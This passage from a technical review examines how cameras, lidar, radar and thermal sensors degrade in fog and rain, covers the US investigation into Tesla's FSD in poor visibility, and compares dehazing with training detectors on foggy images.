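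Few tests use real images, and their baselines vary. YOLOv3 trained on clear images scored 28.8 on RTTS in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 42.8 in Sun and colleagues' experiments. That difference is larger than any of the gains on real haze reported here, so scores from different papers can't be ranked against each other. RASS's real test has only 100 photographs, drawn from collections made for sharpening and enlarging images, not from driving.

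## The case for adding other sensors or stopping

Restoring an image and retraining a network both depend on what the camera recorded. In the earlier fog example, a dark coat and a wall 200 m away are stored with the same brightness, so no program can tell them apart from those values. Supporters of other sensors argue that a vehicle should measure such a scene with a sensor that still works in fog. A vehicle without one should detect that the camera has failed and slow down, hand control to a driver or land.

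Those who favor adding other sensors or stopping accept that most foggy images hold more information than a network trained on clear images can use. But they argue that a vehicle can't rely on that extra information, because the distance at which it runs out changes from minute to minute with the weather.

### What each sensor keeps in fog and rain

A droplet scatters a wave strongly unless the wavelength is much longer than the droplet's width. Fog droplets are roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, about 20 times the wavelength of visible light. Most car lidars use near-infrared light, whose wavelength is less than twice that of visible light, so fog scatters it about as much. Car radar uses radio waves about 3.9 mm long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost undisturbed.

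The table gives the share of the signal that survives in the example fog, where visibility is 100 m. Light from an object crosses the fog once to reach a camera, while a lidar, a gated camera or a radar sends out its own signal, which crosses the fog twice.

| Distance to object | Camera | Lidar or gated camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 55% | 30% | over 95% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% | over 95% |
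| 100 m | 5% | 0.2% | over 95% |

Lidar loses more light than a camera but has the advantage of timing its echoes. An echo from a droplet 5 m away returns after 33 billionths of a second and one from a car 50 m away after 333, so software can in principle tell them apart. But many lidars report only the strongest one or two echoes, and in dense fog the strongest often comes from the droplets. This is why filling in lidar distances with a camera image worked so badly in the fog chamber.

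A gated camera uses the same timing to exclude light reflected by the fog nearest the car. If its shutter opens 200 billionths of a second after the flash, it records nothing from the first 30 m, where the droplets reflect most strongly. It was the most accurate method in the chamber's fog, but fog still weakens its light on the way out and back. It also cannot record colour, so it can't tell a red traffic light from a green one.

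Rain narrows the gap between radar and lidar. Raindrops are a millimetre or two across, close enough to the radar's wavelength to absorb and scatter some of the signal. The International Telecommunication Union's formula predicts that rain of 50 mm per hour leaves about 42% of a radar signal over 100 m and back. The mist formula of Tremblay and colleagues gives almost the same figure for light. This loss shortens the radar's range only modestly, because an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. A car just detectable at 100 m in dry air would be detectable at about 83 m in this rain. For lidar, water on surfaces is often a worse problem than falling rain. A wet road reflects the beam forwards like a mirror, so little of it returns, and the spray behind a lorry produces false points.

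Radar's main weakness is that it locates objects poorly from side to side. The width of its beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A 10 cm antenna produces a beam of 0.039 radians, which is 3.9 m wide at 100 m, wider than a traffic lane. The camera in the earlier examples covers 10 cm per pixel at that distance. An ordinary radar can therefore detect a stationary object 100 m ahead without distinguishing a stopped car in the lane from a parked car beside it or a sign above it. Older radar software often ignored stationary objects for this reason. Newer imaging radars combine many small antennas to act like a wider one, which can narrow the beam to about 1 degree, or 1.7 m at 100 m. Radar measures speed directly, from the change in the wave's frequency, but it can't read lane markings, signs or traffic lights.

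Thermal cameras record the infrared light that objects give off, at wavelengths of 8 to 14 thousandths of a millimetre, so a pedestrian stands out against a cooler road even without street lighting. These wavelengths are about the width of a fog droplet, so thermal cameras have a clear advantage in haze and light fog but a much smaller one in dense fog. Rain cools wet surfaces towards the same temperature, which lowers contrast. Ordinary glass blocks this light, so the camera can't sit behind the windscreen, where a wiper would keep its view clear.

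### Fusion experiments

Different sensors fail in different conditions, and sensor fusion combines them so that one can compensate when another fails. But the network must learn how much to rely on each sensor, and bad-weather training data is as scarce for lidar and radar as for cameras.

Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020) addressed this scarcity in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*. They drove more than 10,000 km in northern Europe with a camera, a gated camera, a lidar and a radar, and collected about 100,000 object labels. Their fusion network weights each sensor in each part of the scene by entropy, a measure of how varied the readings are. A patch of uniform grey fog has an entropy near zero, while a patch containing a car has a higher one, so the network can give less weight to a camera image washed out by fog even though they trained it only on clear weather. The network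 beat earlier methods by more than 8% in average precision on the hardest objects, in clear air as well as in fog and snow.

Part of the same group later developed *SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2024), which combines the same four kinds of sensor. For distant pedestrians in fog, it scored 17.2 points higher in average precision than the next best method.

A more recent experiment found a much smaller effect, but on a different problem. *IAF-Net* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines a colour image with a depth map to find the drivable road at night. It first brightens the image and calculates its average brightness b, from 0 to 1. From b, a small network chooses two weights that add up to 1, one for the colour features and one for the features that describe the shape of surfaces. In a dark scene, it tends to rely more on shape. A later stage raises each attention value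 to the power 1 + 0.5(1 − b), which suppresses weak and probably noisy responses more strongly in the dark. With b = 0.2, a value of 0.9 falls to 0.86, while a value of 0.5 falls to 0.38.

The team tested the network on night scenes from nuScenes and on simulated bad weather. When they trained it on 40% of the data and removed one part at a time, the brightness-based weighting helped most, adding 0.70% to MaxF. MaxF measures the network's best balance between missing road and marking other surfaces as road. There was probably little left to gain, because a road is a large surface that starts right in front of the car.

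Brightness would also be a poor guide in fog. A foggy street by day is brighter than a clear one because airlight raises every dark pixel, so a brightness rule would tend to favour the camera when it is unreliable. The entropy rule avoids this.

### The camera-only reply

Tesla takes the opposite position. It removed the forward radar from its new cars in 2021 and the ultrasonic parking sensors in 2022, and its driving software now uses only cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued publicly in August 2025 that extra sensors make a car less safe because the software has to choose between them and the cameras when they disagree. He made a similar argument in private messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026): "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise."

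When two sensors disagree, the car must risk either a false alarm or a missed obstacle. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real obstacles and reports a false one 1% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.01% of them, but false alarms rise to about 2%. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms drop to 0.01%, but misses rise to about 2%. An ordinary radar that reports every bridge and road sign as a possible obstacle makes this choice harder.

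Fusion systems can avoid such all-or-nothing rules by weighting each measurement according to its expected error. For example, a radar might place a lorry at 60 m with a typical error of 1 m, while a camera network in fog places it at 80 m with a typical error of 15 m. The standard method weights each by one over the square of its error, so the radar counts 225 times as much and the combined distance is 60.1 m. But if the network still outputs a clear-weather error of 2 m, the camera gets a fifth of the total weight and the combined distance is 64 m. Disagreement between sensors is therefore most harmful when the software doesn't account for one of them getting worse. This is at least as strong a reason to check the sensors better as it is to remove one.

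Musk's position was narrower than his public slogan. In the same messages, he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek, a news site often critical of Tesla, replies that imaging radars are now widely available. It also reports that Tesla engineers tried to talk Musk out of removing radar, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras.

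Tesla's second argument is that using the camera better removes the problem. In an April 2025 earnings call, the company said its "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A camera chip measures light as electric charge, and software normally converts the readings into a picture for people, often with only 256 levels per colour. Tesla appears to mean that it skips this conversion and gives the raw readings to the network.

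Raw readings can help where the conversion discards detail. In the example fog, the coat and the wall at 200 m differ by a fifth of a level, which rounding erases. A chip that records 4,096 levels would store a difference of about 3 levels. But light arrives randomly, which adds noise that processing cannot avoid. If a pixel holds up to 10,000 electrons, the difference is about 8 electrons and the noise is about 89. Averaging over the roughly 21 pixels that the pedestrian covers reduces the noise to about 19 electrons, still more than twice the difference.

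Glare has a similar limit. Raw readings can recover bright areas that the conversion would have turned plain white, but not pixels that the sun has saturated, because those give the same reading however much more light arrives. Sunlight scattered by a dirty windscreen also veils the picture, much as fog does. So the technique may well reduce the effect of glare, but it can't "eliminate" glare when the sun shines straight into the camera.

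### How a vehicle can notice that its camera is failing

Degradation detection is a system's own check on whether its cameras can still pick out what they need to. The simplest kind measures the image. Road markings are useful for this, because the same white paint appears at several distances. Suppose paint and asphalt differ by 74 brightness levels at 10 m and by 30 at 40 m. The haze formula then gives

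β = ln(74/30) / (40 − 10) = 0.03 per metre

which means a visibility of about 100 m. The airlight cancels out, so the program doesn't need to know it. The method needs visible markings and fairly uniform fog.

Other checks use a neural network trained to recognise fogged, blocked or dazzled images, monitor the perception network's confidence, or compare the camera's output with a map or another sensor. If a map shows a road sign 80 m ahead and the camera doesn't detect it until it is 30 m away, something is probably wrong. Radar or lidar allows the same kind of comparison even on unmapped roads. A camera-only car has to judge the camera from its own images, and the ACDC tests showed that a network's confidence is an unreliable guide.

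Once the vehicle has an estimate of how far its detector still works, it can choose a speed that lets it stop within that distance. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 5 m/s², a detection distance of 40 m allows 56 km/h, and 20 m allows 36 km/h. In Jiang and colleagues' rainy test-track experiment, the distance at which a dummy pedestrian was reliably detected ranged from 8 to 35 m across five detectors, which corresponds to speeds of 19 to 52 km/h. The safe speed therefore depends on the network as well as the weather.

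A system that detects camera degradation can miss it and carry on, or it can give a needless alert, warning or braking although the camera is working well enough. Needless alerts are hard to avoid because bad visibility is rare. Suppose 1% of driving minutes have dangerously poor visibility, and the detector catches 99% of them but also raises an alert in 1% of the good minutes. In 10,000 minutes, it gives 99 correct alerts and 99 needless ones. A driver who finds that half the warnings are wrong will start to ignore them, and a car that brakes at each one may be hit from behind. Raising the detector's threshold reduces needless alerts but increases missed ones.

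Complaints about needless braking put pressure on carmakers to make their systems less sensitive. For example, NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas and closed it in July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The investigation was not specifically about weather.

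### The US investigation of Tesla

NHTSA's largest current inquiry into camera degradation concerns missed and late alerts in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over.

The inquiry began on October 17, 2024, with four crashes in which cars using FSD had entered areas of poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) attributes the poor visibility to conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused a reported injury. NHTSA wanted to know whether the software could detect such conditions and respond properly. It initially estimated that 2.4 million cars were affected.

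On March 18, 2026, NHTSA closed this first stage and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the step at which it decides whether to seek a recall. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In other crashes identified from Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

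According to NHTSA, Tesla developed its degradation detection when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 28, 2023 on June 27, 2024, and started work on an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, so it probably would not have changed the other six. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labeling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

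NHTSA opened the second stage with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which has the same title as the first-stage document. It extends the inquiry to about 3.2 million cars and adds six recent incidents for analysis. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the regulator usually finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by about September 2027.

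On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The fourth concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had handed over during the first stage. NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and asks for the related messages, test records and safety assessments. The document's contents are not public. Its title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but not how large the benefit was or under what conditions.

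Several other requests concern the two errors of degradation detection, missed and needless detections. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and then how long it takes to issue an alert and to switch off. For each crash, it wants the interval between the last alert and the impact. It asks how many correct, missed and needless detections the system produced, where Tesla set the threshold, and what trade-offs Tesla noticed when it reduced needless braking in poor visibility. It also asks why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A softer alert makes needless warnings less annoying but correct ones easier to overlook.

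Much of the research on degraded images is about rain, but rain is mostly outside the case because the letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. A footnote adds that wipers may clear general rain and headlights may deal with darkness. Wipers clear drops from the glass in front of a forward camera, but they don't remove the mist formed by distant drops or clean the cameras on the sides of the car.

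NHTSA alleges that the system failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver, not that a car without radar is defective. The nine crashes among 3.2 million cars are not enough to calculate a crash rate, because the number of miles driven in such conditions is unknown and the crash count may be too low. The requested monthly mileage in each driving mode could fill part of that gap. The evidence best supports the narrower point that, in actual crashes, the warning came too late or not at all.

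Tesla's answers were due by August 12, 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the individual crashes. The case still appeared to be open in early December. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article generated by AI from public information and published on December 5, describes it as ongoing, with the same nine crashes, and mentions no recall. The article also reports that FSD V15, which Tesla began to release in November, adjusts the car's speed differently in bad weather. Tesla claims that V15 reduced critical driver interventions 25-fold but has not given the baseline, as Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. The claim is therefore weak evidence of how V15 performs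 in fog or glare.

### Safety standards and the limits of a system

An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, which can include road types, speeds, places, times of day and weather. The term comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering body SAE International that also sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, which includes FSD (Supervised), the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the system drives by itself within its domain and the driver must take over on request. At Level 4, the system has to reach a safe stop without help.

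A narrow domain makes the safety case easier. A developer that excludes visibility below 200 m has to show only that the vehicle notices when it is about to enter thicker fog, not that the cameras work in it. Tesla's public statements suggest almost no weather limit. In its letter, NHTSA quotes a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether these are accurate. Musk was replying to a post with a video stating that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Without a stated weather limit, drivers have no reason to expect the system to fail in bad weather, so they depend on it to alert them.

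ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A camera dazzled by a low sun is working as built, so the older standard for electronic faults, ISO 26262, doesn't cover the danger. In ISO 21448, the low sun is a triggering condition. The standard divides driving situations into known safe, known hazardous, unknown hazardous and unknown safe, and says the developer should shrink both hazardous groups. Developers use testing and road data to identify unknown hazards, then improve the sensors or software, or restrict the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. The standard sets no minimum visibility and does not require any particular sensor.

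UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It requires the manufacturer to declare how far ahead the system can detect objects, which must be at least 46 m for a system limited to 60 km/h. The system must also detect conditions that shorten this range and compensate, for example by refusing to switch on, driving more slowly or returning control to the driver. When it asks the driver to take over, it must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it starts an emergency stop of its own.

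At 100 km/h, a car covers 278 m in ten seconds, so a system that recognises a fog bank only on entering it may drive well inside before the driver takes control. It must therefore either slow down at once or detect the fog from farther away. The United States does not apply these regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can investigate afterwards, as it has done with Tesla.

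### When there is no driver to take over

A driverless taxi can't hand control to its passenger. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that they have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. If the cameras fail during a trip, such a vehicle can only slow down, pull over or get help from remote staff.

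Operators therefore try to keep their vehicles off the road in the worst weather. When Tesla invited its first robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, it warned that service might be limited or unavailable in bad weather. Waymo, the largest American operator, uses cameras, lidar and radar together, but still suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area during a flash flood warning in December 2025. Extra sensors let a vehicle work in a wider range of weather, but no current sensor reliably measures the depth of water on a road.

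Stopping also has risks. In April 2023, several driverless Waymo cars stopped in dense fog and blocked a San Francisco street. A car that stops in a lane on a foggy motorway may be hit by a driver who notices it too late. An operator can avoid much of this risk by watching the forecast and ending trips early, but fog banks and dust clouds are often too local to forecast.

Adding sensors and stopping are both harder for a small drone than for a car. Every sensor adds weight, although the parts are shrinking. DJI's Air 3S, a 724 g camera drone released in 2024, has a small forward-facing lidar for detecting obstacles at night. Lidar will not help it much in fog, for the reasons given above, and a radar small enough to fit has a short antenna and therefore a wide beam. Landing also depends on the failing camera. Aviation rules keep most drones out of thick fog, but a drone caught in it has to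 land while its camera can still detect the ground, so a late alert may leave it without a safe way to stop.

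## Does restoration beat training on degraded images?

Researchers who restore images and those who retrain networks agree that a network trained on clean images fails to use information that a foggy image still contains. They disagree about whether the network itself should learn to use that information, or a separate restoration model that processes the image first. A result from information theory seems to favour retraining, but it applies fully only to a perfect classifier.

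### What processing can and cannot add

Call the camera image x, the restored image z and the correct answer y, for example whether a pedestrian is present. The restorer computes z from x alone, so z can depend on y only through x. In this situation the data processing inequality holds:

I(z, y) ≤ I(x, y)

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. A restored image therefore never contains more information about the pedestrian than the raw image did. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) explains the consequence for an ideal classifier, which knows the true probability of each class for every possible image and always picks the most probable one. Its error rate is never lower on processed images than on raw ones.

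No real network is ideal, and one trained on clean images has learned the wrong probabilities for fog. A restorer can help it by making foggy images look more like its training images. Turgeman and Tirer regard this case as obvious. They study a harder one, in which the classifier trains on a limited number of the same kind of noisy images it will be used on.

In their model, each example consists of d measurements, and the two classes differ in their average measurements. The classifier averages N labeled examples of each class and assigns a new example to the class with the closer average. When d is large, its error rate is approximately

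Q(√S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4S·N²)))

where S measures how far apart the classes lie compared with the noise, and Q(u) is the chance that a standard normal random number exceeds u. The processing step reduces d by discarding combinations of measurements that contain only noise, and it leaves S unchanged. Take S = 2.25 and let the processing halve d from 2,000 to 1,000. With 100 labeled examples per class, the formula gives an error rate of 26% before processing and 20% after it. With 5,000 examples per class, the rates are 7.5% and 7.1%. With unlimited examples, both are 6.7%.

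This gain does not violate the inequality. A program can learn from unlabeled examples which measurements to discard, so the extra information comes from its training data, not from the picture. An image restorer has the same advantage, because it may have trained on thousands of clean, unlabeled photographs. Turgeman and Tirer tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after adding noise to all of them. They trained a denoising network on 15,000 clean, unlabeled photographs, then trained classifiers on either the noisy images or the denoised ones. Denoising reduced the classifiers' errors. As the number of labeled images increased, the relative gain first grew and then shrank.

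If this argument is right, restoration should help a network trained on clean images considerably, but help one trained on the same degradation much less. With enough labeled bad-weather images, the gain should fall to zero or below, because a restorer can also remove useful detail. Restoration should help most when labels are scarce and the restorer has plenty of training data.

### Tests from 2018 to 2024

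Sakaridis and colleagues made an early comparison in the study that introduced Foggy Cityscapes. They tested Dilation10, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, on the 101 real images of Foggy Driving, both before and after fine-tuning it on 498 images with synthetic fog. In some runs, they first dehazed the fine-tuning and test images with one of three programs: the dark channel prior, a small neural network called MSCNN, or non-local dehazing, which relies on a clear photograph having only a few hundred distinct colours. The table gives the mIoU.

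| Network | No dehazing | MSCNN | Dark channel | Non-local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | 34.9 | 34.7 | 29.9 | 29.3 |
| Fine-tuned on synthetic fog | 37.8 | 37.1 | 37.4 | 36.6 |

Contrary to the prediction, the clean-trained network gained nothing from dehazing and lost 5 points or more with two of the programs. Dehazing evidently adds artifacts that can be as unfamiliar to the network as the fog was. Fine-tuning on dehazed images recovered nearly all of the loss. When the team fine-tuned with thinner synthetic fog, MSCNN was slightly ahead, at 38.3 against 37.6, but a difference that small on 101 images means little.

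Sakaridis and colleagues offer two reasons for the poor results. First, dehazing tends to leave worse artifacts than fog simulation because it has to solve for unknowns, while adding fog to a clear image is a forward calculation. Second, the haze formula assumes that pixel values are proportional to light, but cameras apply a brightness curve, called gamma, before storing a picture. The datasets did not record this curve, so the dehazing programs used a guess. The team also asked people which of two pictures was more suitable for safe driving. On synthetic fog, people preferred the foggy original to every dehazed version. On real fog, only the dark channel prior beat the original, and the margin was narrow.

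*Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) repeats the test in dense real fog with the network RefineNet. On the 40 labeled Foggy Zurich images, fine-tuning without dehazing reached an mIoU of 36.7, against 29.1 to 36.1 for the dehazed versions. On the densest images of Foggy Driving, however, fine-tuning with MSCNN dehazing reached 40.0, against 36.6 for fine-tuning alone. This is one of the few cases in which restoration helped a network that had also trained on fog, though the lead disappeared on the common classes alone (60.6 against 60.8).

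Better training had a larger effect than any dehazer. The paper's own method trains the network in stages on increasingly thick fog, adding unlabeled real photographs to the synthetic ones. Without dehazing, it scored 43.0 on the same dense images and 46.8 on Foggy Zurich, but its score on clear images fell from 67.2 to 59.6. To avoid that loss, the researchers kept both networks and used a fog-density estimator to choose between them for each image. On an equal mix of clear and foggy images, this combination scored 62.2, against 54.3 for the clear-weather network and 58.1 for the fog network. Like restoration, it leaves a tested clear-weather network in place.

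The clearest early confirmation of the theory came from image classification. *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2018) added haze at five densities to Caltech-256, a collection of about 30,000 photographs, and tested eight dehazing methods with three classifiers. The table shows the accuracy of one of the classifiers, AlexNet, in the densest haze.

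| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 71.7% |
| Clear | Hazy | 21.7% |
| Clear | Hazy, restored by MSCNN | 42.5% |
| Hazy | Hazy | 51.9% |

In tests by Pei and colleagues, haze lowered classification accuracy by 50 points. Training on hazy images recovered 30 of those points, while MSCNN, the best of the eight dehazing methods they tried, recovered 21. Dehazing both the training and test images gave about the same accuracy as dehazing neither. The result was similar on 4,610 real hazy photographs from the internet, in 20 classes. PSNR hardly predicted which dehazing method would give the best classification. Pei and colleagues note that better methods might change the answer, which is a fair caution because the eight they tested are now old.

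Restoration did worse on rain. Li, Araujo and colleagues (2019), in *Single Image Deraining*, labeled about 2,500 real rainy images from car cameras and 2,048 from traffic surveillance cameras. They processed the images with five rain-removal networks, then ran four detectors trained on ordinary photographs. The mAP fell in 35 of the 40 combinations of network, detector and image set. YOLOv3, the best detector on both sets, dropped from 27.8 on the raw driving images to between 23.8 and 26.7. Only Faster R-CNN on the driving images improved notably, from 16.5 to as much as 23.4, but it had the lowest starting score of the four, and Li and colleagues consider it an unreliable guide.

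Unless the paper's description contains a mistake, Li and colleagues matched each image set to the wrong restoration networks, which weakens their experiment. They observed that the rain in the driving images mostly resembled drops on the lens, and that the surveillance images resembled rain with mist. But they describe using networks trained on rain and mist for the driving images, and networks trained on drops for the surveillance images.

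*Towards Unified Deep Image Deraining* (2023), a later survey, found the opposite. Every deraining method raised the precision of an unchanged YOLOv3. Unlike the 2019 images, which showed real rain, the survey's test set, BDD350, almost certainly has synthetic rain, because it was built to score deraining and detection on the same images, and scoring deraining requires a clean original. Even so, the results of some of the newest methods worsened quickly when boxes had to be more accurate to count as correct.

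RESIDE, the 2019 dehazing benchmark that includes the RTTS photographs, emphasised that a better image-quality score need not mean better detection. *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions* (Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues, 2024) compared training on all kinds of weather, adding synthetic weather to training images, and restoring images before detection. It found training on bad weather generally more effective than restoration, according to Pouladi and colleagues, who summarise both papers.

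### The University of Victoria fog study

Pouladi and colleagues at the University of Victoria in Canada made the most systematic comparison of restoration and training on degraded images, for cameras that look for small drones against the sky. They used 5,834 labeled images, keeping a tenth for validation and a tenth for testing. They trained the nano, small and medium sizes of the YOLO11 detector on five mixes each, in which images with synthetic fog replaced 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100% of the clean images. They then tested all 15 detectors on clean images, on five densities of synthetic fog and on restored versions of the foggy images.

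To choose a restorer, they compared four methods on another drone dataset. DehazeFormer had the highest PSNR at every density, from 39.3 dB in the lightest fog to 23.9 dB in the densest. They trained the restorer on the same kind of synthetic fog it later had to remove, so the test favoured restoration, as it favoured the detectors trained on fog.

The clean-trained detectors missed more drones as the fog thickened, but their false alarms rose little. Restoration improved mAP for all three sizes but never brought it back to the level for clean images. Putting fog in the training images improved it more. Most of that gain came from including any fog at all, and the differences between the mixes were small. Once a detector had trained on fog, it scored similarly on foggy and restored images, and sometimes better on the foggy ones.

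Pouladi and colleagues then tested whether these gains carry over to tracking, in which a program links the detections from frame to frame. They scored it by multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) / true object positions

The counts cover all frames of a video. An identity switch occurs when the tracker mistakes an object it has been following for a new one. A perfect tracker scores 1, and a tracker that reports nothing scores 0. The score is negative if the errors outnumber the true positions. The table shows ByteTrack's scores on one clip, Video 02, in the densest fog.

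| Detector | Training images | Foggy video | Restored video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | clean | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| Nano | 50% fog | 0.566 | 0.663 |
| Nano | 100% fog | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| Small | clean | 0.000 | 0.639 |
| Small | 50% fog | 0.578 | 0.108 |
| Small | 100% fog | 0.771 | 0.759 |
| Medium | clean | 0.000 | −0.578 |
| Medium | 50% fog | 0.373 | 0.422 |
| Medium | 100% fog | 0.181 | 0.711 |

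Restoration turned the clean-trained small detector from useless into fairly good, but it ruined the same detector trained on 50% fog. All the scores are multiples of 1/83, so the clip probably has 83 labeled drone positions. The paper also reports IDF1, which is twice the number of correctly identified positions divided by the sum of true and reported positions. Solving the equations for the two scores together gives approximate counts, which are enough to estimate what happened.

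On the raw foggy video, the small detector trained on 50% fog found the drone about 50 times, with at most one false alarm. On the restored video, it found the drone about 34 times and raised about 25 false alarms. The medium detector trained on clean images found nothing in the fog. After restoration, it found the drone about 13 times and raised about 61 false alarms. Pouladi and colleagues suggest that restoration leaves halos and distorted edges, which matter a great deal when the target covers only a few pixels. The detectors trained on fog had also not been trained on images restored by DehazeFormer.

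The small detector's reversal is an extreme case, however. In the same table, the medium detector trained entirely on fog gained a lot from restoration. A better guide is the average over all three detector sizes and the four videos the paper reports, again in the densest fog with ByteTrack.

| Training images | Mean MOTA, foggy | Mean MOTA, restored | Runs that restoration improved |
|---|---|---|---|
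| Clean | 0.10 | 0.34 | 10 of 12 |
| 50% fog | 0.49 | 0.44 | 4 of 12 |
| 100% fog | 0.51 | 0.50 | 5 of 12 |

These results are close to what the information argument predicts. Restoration more than tripled the score of detectors trained on clean images. Training on fog raised the score further, and restoration then added nothing on average. Results vary so much between videos that the small loss in the second row could be due to chance. Pouladi and colleagues conclude that training on fog is more dependable, and that a practical system might use restoration only when its detector needs it.

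### Do the synthetic results hold in real weather?

All the fog in the Victoria study came from one program, and the researchers acknowledge that their results do not establish what would happen in real fog. In *From Filters to VLMs*, Aryashad, Razmara and colleagues (2025) tested the same restoration methods on synthetic and real fog. They varied only the processing applied before an unchanged YOLO11 detector and Mask2Former segmentation network. The synthetic images came from Foggy Cityscapes at the middle density (visibility of about 300 m), and the real ones were ACDC's foggy validation images.

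The study tested 34 processing chains built from three kinds of tool. The classical filters were the dark channel prior, CLAHE (which raises contrast separately in each part of the image) and Multi-Scale Retinex (which evens out the lighting). The restoration networks included two versions of DehazeFormer, one trained on Foggy Cityscapes and one trained earlier on other hazy images. The third kind was general image-editing models, Flux and Nano Banana, which were given written instructions to remove the fog. The table shows the detector's mAP for some of the chains.

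| Processing | Synthetic fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.95 | 37.32 |
| DehazeFormer trained on Foggy Cityscapes | 25.57 | 35.63 |
| DehazeFormer trained on other haze | 23.79 | 38.04 |
| CLAHE | 23.83 | 37.73 |
| Dark channel prior | 23.69 | 35.08 |
| FocalNet | 23.53 | 37.27 |
| MITNet | 22.51 | 28.32 |
| Flux with detailed instructions | 23.76 | 37.78 |
| Nano Banana | 19.41 | 23.48 |

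The clear versions of the synthetic images scored 25.60, so the DehazeFormer trained on Foggy Cityscapes recovered 99% of the accuracy lost to fog. On real fog, detection was worse with the same network than with no processing. Of the 34 chains, 27 improved detection in synthetic fog, but only 6 did so in real fog, where the largest gain was 0.7 points. For segmentation in real fog, the raw images had a panoptic quality of 48.5, and the best of the 34 chains reached 48.0.

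Aryashad and colleagues attribute the restorer's failure on real fog to overfitting. They say it learned the pattern of synthetic fog, which they describe as uniform and independent of depth, instead of the behaviour of real fog. But the fog in Foggy Cityscapes thickens with distance, so that part of the explanation is wrong. More likely causes are the single fog density and single airlight colour in each synthetic image, the errors at object borders, and the restorer's training on streets and a camera nearly identical to those in the synthetic test. Aryashad and colleagues also write that all the classical filters failed on real fog, but their table shows that CLAHE improved detection by 0.4 points.

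The study has no clear-weather score for the ACDC scenes, so it cannot show how much accuracy the detector lost in real fog or how much a perfect restorer could have recovered. If the fog had lowered accuracy by only 2 points, a gain of 0.7 would be respectable. The team also did not retrain the detector or the segmentation network on fog, so the experiment shows how restoration behaves in real fog but not how it compares with retraining.

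The image-editing models' results depended heavily on the wording of the request. Flux scored 29.5 on real fog with the instruction "Remove fog" and 37.8 with longer instructions to keep the layout of the scene and preserve every car, pedestrian and traffic light. People and an AI judge, whose ratings agreed closely, rated these pictures as clearer than those from the DehazeFormer trained on Foggy Cityscapes, but the detector did better on DehazeFormer's. Both editing models needed more than 30 seconds per picture. Even DehazeFormer took 1.2 seconds for a full-size frame on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels 17 m in that time.

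Saptoto, Andono and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Weather-Adaptive Dehazing Effects on YOLOv9 Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, tested classical filters on DAWN, a collection of real images of fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. Their detector had already been trained on DAWN's raw images and reached an mAP of 69.4. With a filter matched to each kind of weather, recall rose by 12.3% and precision by 7.1%, but mAP fell by 14.7%.

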